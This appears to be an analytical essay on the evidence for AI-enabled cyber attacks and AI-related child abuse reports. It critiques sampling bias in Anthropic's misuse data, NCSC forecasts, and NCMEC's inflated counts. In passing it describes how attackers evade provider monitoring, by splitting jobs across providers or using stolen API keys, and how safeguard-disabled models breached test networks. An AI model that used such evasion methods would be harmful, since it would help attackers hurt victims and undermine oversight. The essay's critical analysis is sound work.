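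Each of these conditions can favour some activities over others. A request for malware is fairly easy to recognise, while commands for moving around a network look much like a system administrator's ordinary work. That would make the 6.5% too low. But an intruder who spends days inside a network leaves a long record, so the case is more likely to meet the requirement for detail. That would make the figure too high.

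A short formula shows how much this could matter. Let s be an activity's share of the sample, and k the number of times likelier an account with that activity is to enter the sample than an account without it. The true share among people who misuse Claude for hacking is then

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If accounts that moved around networks were half as likely as others to enter the sample, their true share would be 12% instead of 6.5%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 3.4%. If malware writers were three times as likely to enter as everyone else, their true share would be 41% instead of 67.3%. These values of k are guesses, because Anthropic has published nothing that could be used to estimate them.

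A conventional margin of error would make the share of 54 accounts out of 832 look more precise than it is. The 95% interval runs from about 4.8% to 8.2%, but it allows only for chance in a random sample, and this sample was not random. It also doesn't account for hackers who use another company's model or no model at all.

The results here also depend on whether one counts accounts or observations. Movement inside a network appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up 0.7% of the 13,873 observations. Both figures are correct, so someone could play the danger up or down by choosing which one to cite.

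Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, which they present as a sign that attackers are becoming more dangerous. They accept that better detection may have contributed, but it could account for the whole increase. Suppose Anthropic caught 150 accounts at medium risk or above and 300 lower-risk accounts in the first six months, which gives 33%. If it then became two and a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts, and the attackers did not change, it would catch 375 of them and the same 300 others, which gives 56%.

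Because the score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the "observed or potential" impact, it does not measure harm. Someone who builds working malware and never uses it can receive a substantial score. Guru and colleagues chose this design so that investigators would notice such people early, and they warn that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

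### Anthropic's data in Verizon's breach report

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the latest in the American telecommunications company's widely cited annual series, includes an earlier version of Anthropic's data, covering 793 accounts up to February 2026. Its acknowledgements list Guru and Klein among its research partners. Because the two publications share this data, similar figures in them are not independent evidence.

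Verizon also disclosed that Anthropic had rated fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts as high or critical risk. If the June study used the same scale, its increase from 33% to 56% was almost entirely a shift from low to medium risk.

More usefully, Verizon compared the accounts with its own data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, from nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network that the banned users had sought AI help with, but it was the starting point of 16% of the breaches, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data.

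This comparison is a step towards measuring uplift because it relates the use of AI to what happened to victims. It is still rough, because the share could stay steady while the number of attacks grew. The two datasets also overlap for only eight months (the breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025), and Verizon notes that its data would miss fraud against individuals.

Software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and 32% of the entry techniques in Anthropic's data also involved exploiting such flaws. Verizon called this concerning but did not attribute the 31% to AI. The figure covers all break-ins through software flaws, with or without AI. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, an article on a security news site, wrongly attributed it to AI in its headline: "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report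 Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks*, published by Thailand's official computer emergency team, then repeated the mistake, citing Hackread as its source.

Verizon itself misstated another number. In its report, 15 is the median number of techniques for which a banned user sought AI assistance, but on its website Verizon wrote that generative AI now bolsters "15% different attack techniques." That phrase is meaningless, and removing the percentage sign would make the claim false, because Guru and colleagues counted 482 techniques across all the accounts.

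Verizon also called Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 a "watershed moment", citing only Anthropic. This endorsement shows that experienced analysts found the account believable, but it adds no evidence that it is true.

### The report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so percentages calculated from them wouldn't show how common each kind of misuse is. The table compares the report's hacking section with the 2025 complaints.

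| Criticism of the GTG-1002 report | Hacking cases in the September 2026 report |
|---|---|
| No indicators of compromise | Indicators for five of the six groups described in detail |
| No outside check | One group matches a campaign that Microsoft observed; the other cases rest mainly on Anthropic's account |
| Human role unclear | Described case by case, with no overall percentage |
| No measure of what AI added | Uplift defined, but no comparison with similar attackers working without AI |
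| Commercial interest | Unchanged |

The group without indicators is GTG-10007, a team of Chinese-speaking hackers and the nearest equivalent to GTG-1002 in the new report.

The outside match concerns GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic found that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Microsoft (2026) had already described these hotel attacks on 31 July under the name CaptiveCrunch. It attributed them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

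Microsoft could see the hijacked networks and infected computers, which Anthropic could not. It published twelve indicators, each with the date it was first seen, the earliest being 27 February 2026. Some details also match. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes a spying program that disguises itself as "Cloud Sync Service". A hotel company can search its own records for these traces, which nobody could do with the November 2025 report.

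The two accounts are less independent on the use of AI, however. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. It writes that the group used AI in "a significant portion" of its operations, but the only evidence it describes from the malware itself is the style and comments of one program, which suggest that the author "might have" had AI assistance. The broader claim about the group's operations may rest partly on the model developers' logs, so a reader who treats Microsoft as an independent source on the AI use could be counting Anthropic's evidence twice.

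The evidence for the group's identity has a similar weakness. Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reports pointing to Midnight Blizzard, which is weaker evidence than reaching the same conclusion independently. ReliaQuest, a security company that wrote about the hotel attacks eight days before Microsoft, offers a more independent view. According to CPO Magazine, ReliaQuest linked a similar campaign to APT28, which belongs to Russia's military intelligence rather than its foreign intelligence service. The evidence is very good that the attacks took place and fairly good that AI played a part, but which Russian agency was responsible is somewhat contested.

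Anthropic did more to measure consequences in the part of the report on influence operations, meaning covert attempts to sway public opinion. It can't tell from its own logs what happens to a text after it leaves Claude, so its investigators looked for the material online and rated how far it had spread. A French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles that the investigators found had attracted little visible attention from real readers. Someone who only counted articles would have inferred a large harm. The finding is favorable to Anthropic, which says it stopped the network early, but other people can check it by looking for the same articles.

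The hacking cases have no such measure. Anthropic defines uplift much as researchers do, and promises to consider speed, scale and depth. In practice it mostly asserts that one person did what would once have taken a team. That may be right. Some of the results were also serious, such as GTG-20006's theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. But the report doesn't estimate how many such thefts would have happened without Claude.

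Anthropic also reports finding no malicious hacking on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. The safeguards on those models may have prevented it, or it may have gone undetected, and only Anthropic is in a position to tell which.

### Was GTG-1002 ever confirmed?

The September report adds no victims' names or indicators for the 2025 campaign. It calls GTG-1002's work a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", whereas the original report called the group state-sponsored without qualification. Anthropic does not explain the change, which may only reflect a new house style.

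No victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign. The accounts that seem to confirm it trace back to Anthropic. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the campaign cites one reference for every technique, and its details match Anthropic's report. The AI Incident Database groups many news stories under a single entry, including The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

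Some copies also contain new details. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a reference catalogue of malware and hacking groups, states that the campaign lasted 18 months and focused on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report. An analyst who read them in Malpedia might think they came from a second investigation.

The campaign may still have been real despite the silence, because organisations seldom disclose that spies have stolen from them, and intelligence agencies have their own reasons to say nothing. Forecasters should treat the account of GTG-1002 as coming from one well-placed source, however many documents repeat it. Anthropic's prediction that such methods would spread has held up better than the details of the case. GTG-20006 is one example with outside support, and Claude's rise on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied is less direct evidence of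 the same trend.

### What company logs will miss

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that model developers will see less and less of what hackers do. It predicts that attackers will switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, if those models become roughly as cost-effective as commercial ones, if the safeguards on commercial models become too strict to work around, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models.

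A shift away from commercial models would distort trends as well as totals. Suppose 100 hacking groups use AI in one year and 80 of them rely on commercial models. The next year 150 groups use AI, but only 60 of them use commercial models. The number of groups using AI has grown by half, but the number that developers could detect has fallen by a quarter. If a company published only its own count, misuse would appear to be falling.

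Attackers can also divide a job among several providers, so that each one sees only a few harmless-looking requests. GTG-1002 did something similar within Claude by breaking its attacks into small tasks, but its sustained activity eventually exposed it. If that activity had been spread over three companies, it might not have triggered an alarm at any of them. Some groups already have the means to do this. GTG-50020, described in the September report, stole keys to several providers' models from a single AI company. These keys are passwords that give software access to a model and identify the customer to bill.

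Misuse through stolen keys is hard to spot even in a provider's own logs. A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on keys taken from Anthropic's customers, so the requests were mixed in with those of the legitimate owners. A study of banned accounts, such as the one by Guru and colleagues, could easily miss a person like this, who may have had no account to ban.

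Finally, the companies decide what to release. Anthropic held back its indicators in 2025 and published many in 2026, and no law required either. Evidence from victims is the best protection against all of these gaps, because a break-in leaves traces on the target's machines whichever model the attacker used. According to the essay, Google already compares the logs of its Gemini models with forensic data from real incidents. That works for attackers who use Gemini, but when attackers run their own models, investigators have only the traces, and AI-written code can look much like code written by people.

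## Three British government assessments of AI and cyber attacks

Intelligence agencies can see some of what AI developers miss, because they help victims after a break-in and intercept messages between attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has written three public assessments of how AI is changing hacking. It released *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, in autumn 2026. Its annual review that November also contained forecasts to 2028. Unlike most sources on AI harm, the NCSC attaches official probabilities to its forecasts, so outsiders can check some of them against events.

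### What "likely" means

The NCSC's analysts follow a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for British intelligence analysts. Each phrase on the yardstick stands for a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
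| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Realistic possibility" is the easiest phrase to misread. In everyday English it suggests a long shot, but here it means nearly even odds.

Press reports of the forecasts often leave out the probability scale. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028. Critical infrastructure includes hospitals, electricity, water and finance. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters story, kept the phrase in its text but not in its headline. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, has "will likely face" in its first sentence and "will face" in its headline. On the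 scale, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%, while "will" implies 100%.

The NCSC's own press office has done the same. In the 2024 assessment, the agency wrote that AI would "likely contribute" to the global ransomware threat, and "likely" means a probability of 55–75%. In its press release, it wrote that AI was "expected to increase" the threat, but "expected" is not a term on the yardstick.

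### The forecasts and their results

The table lists the main forecasts. It takes the November 2026 forecasts from Constantin's (2026) account in *NCSC annual review*. The June 2026 forecast comes from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a speech by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive.

| Date | Forecast | Horizon | Probability | Result by December 2026 |
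|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | January 2026 | 95–100% | Untestable without an estimate of attacks in a world without AI |
| Jan 2024 | "More advanced uses" of AI in hacking are "unlikely" | Before 2025 | 25–35% | No known public case, so apparently right |
| Jan 2024 | AI will "likely contribute" to the ransomware threat | January 2026 | 55–75% | Too vague to fail |
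| May 2025 | Criminal use of AI is "highly likely" to increase | By 2027 | 80–90% | Happened |
| May 2025 | AI will "highly likely" help skilled attackers find and exploit unpatched flaws | To 2027 | 80–90% | Probably happened |
| May 2025 | "Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" are "unlikely" | To 2027 | 25–35% | Depends on the reading |
| May 2025 | "Realistic possibility" that critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | By 2027 | 40–50% | Untestable without a measure of vulnerability |
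| June 2026 | Attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | By 2028 | 55–75% | Open |
| Nov 2026 | AI-powered malware is "highly likely" in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | By 2028 | 80–90% | Open |
| Nov 2026 | China, Russia and other states are "highly likely" to use AI hacking "routinely" | By 2028 | 80–90% | Open |

The forecast that criminal use would grow has the clearest support. Hughes and colleagues saw forum members take up AI coding on a mass scale from January 2026, eight months after the NCSC's forecast. The evidence on unpatched flaws is thinner. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, a trade article, mentions that Google disrupted the first hacking campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for a flaw with no available fix, but this is one company's finding, reported second-hand.

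The NCSC's forecast about automation is harder to judge. In 2025 it expected skilled attackers to have to "remain in the loop". Four months later, the people behind GTG-1002 left most of the hands-on work to Claude but chose the targets and approved the break-ins themselves, much as the NCSC had described.

Laboratory results suggest the opposite. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so these were hardly "advanced" attacks, and no criminal or spy was behind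 them.

The forecast was probably wrong if the NCSC meant that nobody would develop the capability, but it seems right so far if the NCSC meant that attackers would not use it. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Four forecasts have a usable result. If we take the middle of each range, the two on advanced uses and automation score 0.09 each, provided neither event has happened, and the two "highly likely" ones score 0.0225 each. The average is 0.06. If the laboratory tests count as the development of automated attacks, that forecast's score rises to 0.49 and the average to 0.16, so the average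 nearly triples depending on how one word is read. Four forecasts are also far too few to tell whether the NCSC's analysts are well calibrated, and these four were scored only because they could be tested.

### Too vague to test

Most of the other judgements could hardly have turned out wrong. "Almost certain" or "almost certainly" appears 19 times in the NCSC's 2025 assessment and "unlikely" only once. Many of the near-certain statements are about a direction of change, such as the judgement that AI will "continue to make elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective and efficient". That would be true even if AI saved only a few hackers an hour each.

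In 2024 the agency proposed a test for its central forecast. It wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This is a poor test because attacks can rise for many other reasons, including a war or a new way to launder ransom payments, and those increases would also have confirmed the forecast.

Outside data offer a better check on some of the details. The NCSC considered it almost certain that AI was making "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up access) more effective and harder to detect. But phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's data did not rise. This is a reason to put less than 95% on a claim that phishing harm to organisations has grown, though it doesn't refute the NCSC's judgement. The NCSC also expected that by early 2026 AI would give little or no help with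 movement inside a hacked network, and few of the banned hackers in Anthropic's study had used Claude for that.

The November 2026 forecast about ransomware is more specific, but a single attack would fulfil it, so it is a weaker claim than the headlines suggest. If 20 ransomware attacks hit critical infrastructure before the deadline, and each has an independent 9% chance of involving AI-powered malware, there is an 85% chance that at least one does. The NCSC could therefore be right even if about nine in ten such attacks involved no AI-powered malware.

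This forecast will also be hard to score. "By 2028" could mean 14 or 26 months from publication. "AI-powered" might cover any malware that a model helped to write, or only malware that uses a model while it runs. Often only the NCSC and the victim would know whether an attack counted, so the NCSC would be judging its own forecast.

A betting question or insurance trigger based on the forecast should have a lower probability, because the event would also have to become public. If the chance of an attack is 85% and the chance that somebody then discloses the AI malware is 40% (an invented figure), the chance of a public case is 34%.

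### Too slow, or too alarmed?

The NCSC recognised early that attackers were using AI, stating in January 2024 that all types of attacker, skilled and unskilled, already did so to some degree. It was slower to recognise how little data and expertise they would need. In 2024 it wrote that training AI on good data would "remain crucial" to its effective use in hacking up to 2025. The following year it wrote that only highly capable states would be able to exploit AI fully in the near term. GTG-1002 was apparently a state operation, but it relied on a commercial model that anyone could pay for. The NCSC had acknowledged a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, but this was a secondary point in a text that otherwise assumed the opposite.

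Its publishing schedule made the problem worse, because fifteen months passed between the first and second assessments and about eighteen between the second and third. According to Expert Insights, AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete alone was doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, it would grow about twelvefold in eighteen months.

In June 2026, the NCSC and the other Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six officials, including Horne, signed the document. The warning is good evidence that the agencies had changed their minds, since a two-year forecast makes little sense if its assumptions can become outdated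 within months.

The officials' warning is weak evidence of harm. They described no incident, gave no probability and set no deadline beyond "months". CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* observed that the officials cited no secret sources and that their reasoning matched what outside experts had been arguing for months. The article also overstated the warning's precision. It reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available to the public within the year, but the officials had written only that models would exceed industry expectations and transform attack and defence within months.

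Martin reported that, three months later, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That makes the June warning look premature, though a warning can also look like a false alarm because people acted on it.

In November Horne gave a stronger warning, of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the yardstick either, but this warning can be checked against a baseline. In the year to August 2026, according to Constantin, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. If the next year's figures are about the same, Horne was too alarmed. A rise in total reports would be weaker evidence for the warning than a rise in nationally significant cases, because repeated warnings encourage people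 to report minor attacks.

The formal assessments were less alarming than the speeches and headlines. The NCSC wrote in its chapter on *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was "unlikely" to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient. According to the annual review, most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and trickery. Someone who read only the assessments would have had a reasonable picture of 2024 and 2025, but would probably have underestimated how quickly it would become outdated.

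On 1 December, four weeks after the annual review, the agency revised its view again. Its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* followed AISI's test of three models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had designed with the NCSC and that had no deliberately planted route in. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news article by the IT company KBY Technologies, gives the results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

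The NCSC told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That would include its own first two assessments, the second of which was meant to cover the period up to 2027. The second assessment did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

The post revised the agency's view of what models can do but contained little about what attackers were doing with them. The simulated network had no security team to notice the intruder, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British company networks. On the yardstick, "possible – perhaps likely" might mean a probability of 40% to 75%, but no result could prove the statement wrong, because "a proportion"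 could mean 1% or 60%.

### What secrecy adds and costs

The NCSC draws on classified intelligence, industry, academic work and public sources. Its access to victims matters at least as much as the classified intelligence, because companies that would never talk to a journalist may call the NCSC for help. The 337 cases it supported therefore probably include many that no incident database will record.

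Secret intelligence is particularly useful for identifying who was responsible for an attack. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Horne counted 200 state-linked attacks on critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026 and traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks to hostile states. No academic or security company could have produced these national figures.

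None of these counts, however, separates attacks that involved AI from those that did not. The annual review's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways does not show whether AI was involved either. One of the four is exploiting an internet-facing application, and that category includes attacks whether a person or a model found the flaw. The NCSC could provide much better evidence than the withdrawn MIT paper if it recorded which of the cases it supported showed signs of AI and published the totals without naming victims.

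The main drawback of secrecy is that readers have to take the conclusions on trust. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 text, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The released text gives conclusions but describes no attack, victim, intercept or indicator of compromise. Readers can't tell whether "unlikely" rests on two years of watching Russian hackers or on an afternoon's discussion among analysts.

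Readers also can't tell which judgements rely on information from companies, because the NCSC lists "industry knowledge" among its sources for the assessment as a whole. An AI developer might brief the agency on a campaign, the agency might raise its estimate of the threat, and a journalist might then cite the agency as confirmation of the developer's report. This would be circular reporting, even if everyone involved was honest. The NCSC could reduce this risk by stating, for each judgement, whether the main evidence came from its own work or from a company.

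### The secret weakness in encryption

In an episode in December 2026, the government and the companies both kept the details of a claim secret. The episode began with a different finding, on Monday 30 November, when Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the new encryption standards due to replace today's. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted organisations to keep to their existing timetables for adopting the new standards.

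Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption "currently in use". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) explained that this was unrelated to Monday's research. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new", "valid" and "not in the same ballpark" as that research. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partners through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made it.

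The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger could be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, says that each company found weaknesses separately, but it names no algorithms and withholds the methods.

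Official confirmation is worth most when officials were able to check the claim themselves. A cryptographer who has the working can verify a mathematical result without trusting the person who found it, which is not true of a company's claim about who hacked a network. If British mathematicians went through the working, Whitehouse's "valid" is strong new evidence. If they relied on the NSA, it adds much less, and the three official endorsements would all depend on one American judgement. The two companies' separate discoveries may be better corroboration than the governments' endorsements, provided that neither company knew of the other's work.

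In the meantime, outsiders can look at what people with access to the details are doing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* reports that the NCSC called for urgent action but kept its target for the highest-priority work at 1 January 2031, which fits the claim that the danger is not imminent. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027. They only have to change their own systems, whereas the NCSC's date has to suit thousands of organisations, so the gap does not necessarily mean they disagree about the danger.

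All of this evidence concerns capability. No official or company reported that anyone had used the weaknesses to steal secrets, so the episode does not yet add to a count of AI harms.

### When governments repeat companies

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) looks like an independent check on what AI and security companies have reported. A table in the report's summary describes two AI-assisted attacks. In February 2026, a hacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords. In June, another hacker used a team of AI agents to test which malware would get past security products.

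The credit line beneath the table is "GAO analysis of industry reporting", so an analyst who cites the February attack from both a company's report and the GAO has counted one source twice. The GAO adds some judgement by choosing these cases, and it signals doubt about the break-ins with the word "reportedly". It also reviewed agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days. Several of those experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, which may partly explain why a government auditor had to take its examples from industry.

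An official statement is new evidence when the agency observed something itself. The NCSC's incident counts qualify, and AISI's tests qualify as evidence of capability. In the NCSC's December post, its analysts interpret the Zero Energy result but do not add a second one. A confirmation is also new evidence if officials checked the underlying material, such as a mathematical proof or a victim's machine. If they cite a company, the evidence is still the company's. A warning with no stated basis, such as the Five Eyes statement, is evidence of what well-informed people believe. It may deserve some weight as an opinion, but forecasters should not count it as another attack or as another source for one.

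Government decisions can create the same confusion. CyberScoop reports that the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 because of an Amazon threat intelligence report, although older models and open Chinese ones could already do what Amazon had described. Anyone who cites those controls as the government's own proof that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous is relying mostly on Amazon's report.

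## The surge in AI-related child abuse reports that was mostly not AI-generated material

American technology companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse images on their services must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes the reports to the police. Its hotline, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies sent more than 99% of them. The public sent about 170,000, including some 5,700 directly from victims. NCMEC's totals therefore depend mainly on how companies scan for such images and how they fill in the report form.

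In 2023, NCMEC began counting reports connected with generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or video on request. It counted 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's president gave the Senate these figures and presented the 1,325% increase as a sign of offenders' "varied and escalating criminal activity" with AI (DeLaune, 2025). NCMEC then counted 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

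The New York Times published that number in July 2025. Its article, which also ran as The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), described all 485,000 as reports of AI-generated abuse material and attributed 380,000 to Amazon and 75,000 to OpenAI. A day later the Times added that the total included attempts to create such material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The main error remained, because Amazon's reports had nothing to do with anyone generating images.

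By then the claim was spreading. The Times had also quoted a British charity that found 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in six months, and Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* stated that NCMEC "re-affirms those statistics". NCMEC's count did not confirm the charity's, because the charity's analysts had examined videos, while NCMEC had added up forms submitted by companies.

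In September NCMEC published its own half-year figures in *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025). The AI total was 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. NCMEC did not explain why this was lower than the July figure, or lower than the 455,000 reports that the Times had attributed to Amazon and OpenAI alone. It did attribute another large increase, in reports of child sex trafficking, to a new law that required companies to report it. It did not break down the AI total, and a senior official said that the statistics were "not just numbers" but represented "children experiencing unthinkable harm".

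### What Amazon had reported

In a Bloomberg investigation published on 29 January 2026, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The Star also ran the investigation, as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The reports were AI-related only because Amazon had found the files in material from the public web that it intended to use to train AI models. Before training, Amazon scanned this material with software that compared each file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a database of known abuse images of real children, and it reported the matches.

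Even this account overstated the reports' significance. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had set the software to be "over-inclusive", which produced many false positives. In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had made 1,098,047 such reports in 2025, and that when people later reviewed them, they confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

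Over nine months, the public heard that the same reports were of AI-generated abuse images, then that they were of real ones, and finally that nearly all of them were of neither. The 99.6% figure is Amazon's own finding. It partly helps the company, because it means the training data contained much less abuse material than the reports had implied, but it also meant admitting to a million false reports.

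A scanner can classify almost every file correctly and still produce mostly false alarms. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of files. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one file in 1,800 and correctly identified about one in 460,000 as an abuse image, so false alarms outnumbered correct detections by 250 to one.

Amazon also had little reason to be selective. Under the rule for issuing warnings, p > F / (F + M), it makes sense to report a file with a 0.4% chance of being abuse material if missing a real one would be about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Companies that wilfully fail to report face fines, while a needless automated report had almost no consequences for Amazon. The burden of false alarms fell mostly on NCMEC and everyone who relied on its total.

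### One checkbox

NCMEC's reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material), Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn quotes the official definition, which is that the file "contains content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". She and a colleague interviewed companies and NCMEC for a study published in May 2025, and found that companies used the box much more broadly. A company might tick it because somebody had made a new abuse image with AI, typed a request for one, or tried to upload an existing abuse image as part of a prompt. It could also tick the box because it had found an old abuse photograph in its training data.

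AI's contribution to these events varies greatly. If a model refuses a typed request, it produces no image. A user who uploads a photograph of a real child being abused has probably committed a serious crime, but AI had no part in the original abuse. A company could explain the details in a free-text field, but an automated system that files 2,000 reports a day is unlikely to include them.

Pfefferkorn sent NCMEC her letter on the day Bloomberg published its investigation. She wrote that NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for at least a year. Since NCMEC controlled the form, she argued, it should replace the single box with clearer options and correct the public's misunderstanding. She calculated that at least 78% of the reports in the half-year total involved no AI-generated abuse images. She also asked why nobody had got an explanation from Amazon when reports from its AI division rose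 from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000.

NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year modernisation of its reporting systems that would allow more detail. But it said the quality of reports would still depend on what companies chose to enter, and that Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hashes. According to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

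Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would not contain enough information to act on. It said it kept them in a separate channel so that they would not dilute its other reports. But NCMEC wrote to Congress that an Amazon representative had described the systems as "intentionally designed" not to keep information about the underlying content, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

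Amazon told reporters in January that it lacked the data for an actionable report. That claim looks weaker now, because by April it had given NCMEC the web addresses it could find for confirmed abuse images. NCMEC's defence is weaker too, because the separate channel let it identify reports from Amazon's AI division. Even with the old form, it could have published the total with and without those reports in July 2025.

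### Taking 1.5 million reports apart

NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (31 March 2026) gave the first breakdown of the rest. By August, NCMEC had revised one line of it on its web page *Generative AI (GAI)*. Every figure in the table is a minimum, because NCMEC wrote "more than" or "over" before nearly all of them.

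| Reports in 2025, without Amazon's AI division | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate them with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users "engaging" with or altering an abuse file, without text prompts | 145,000 | 145,000 |
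| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| Sum of the lines above | 330,000 | 397,000 |
| Total reports less Amazon's | 400,000 | 400,000 |

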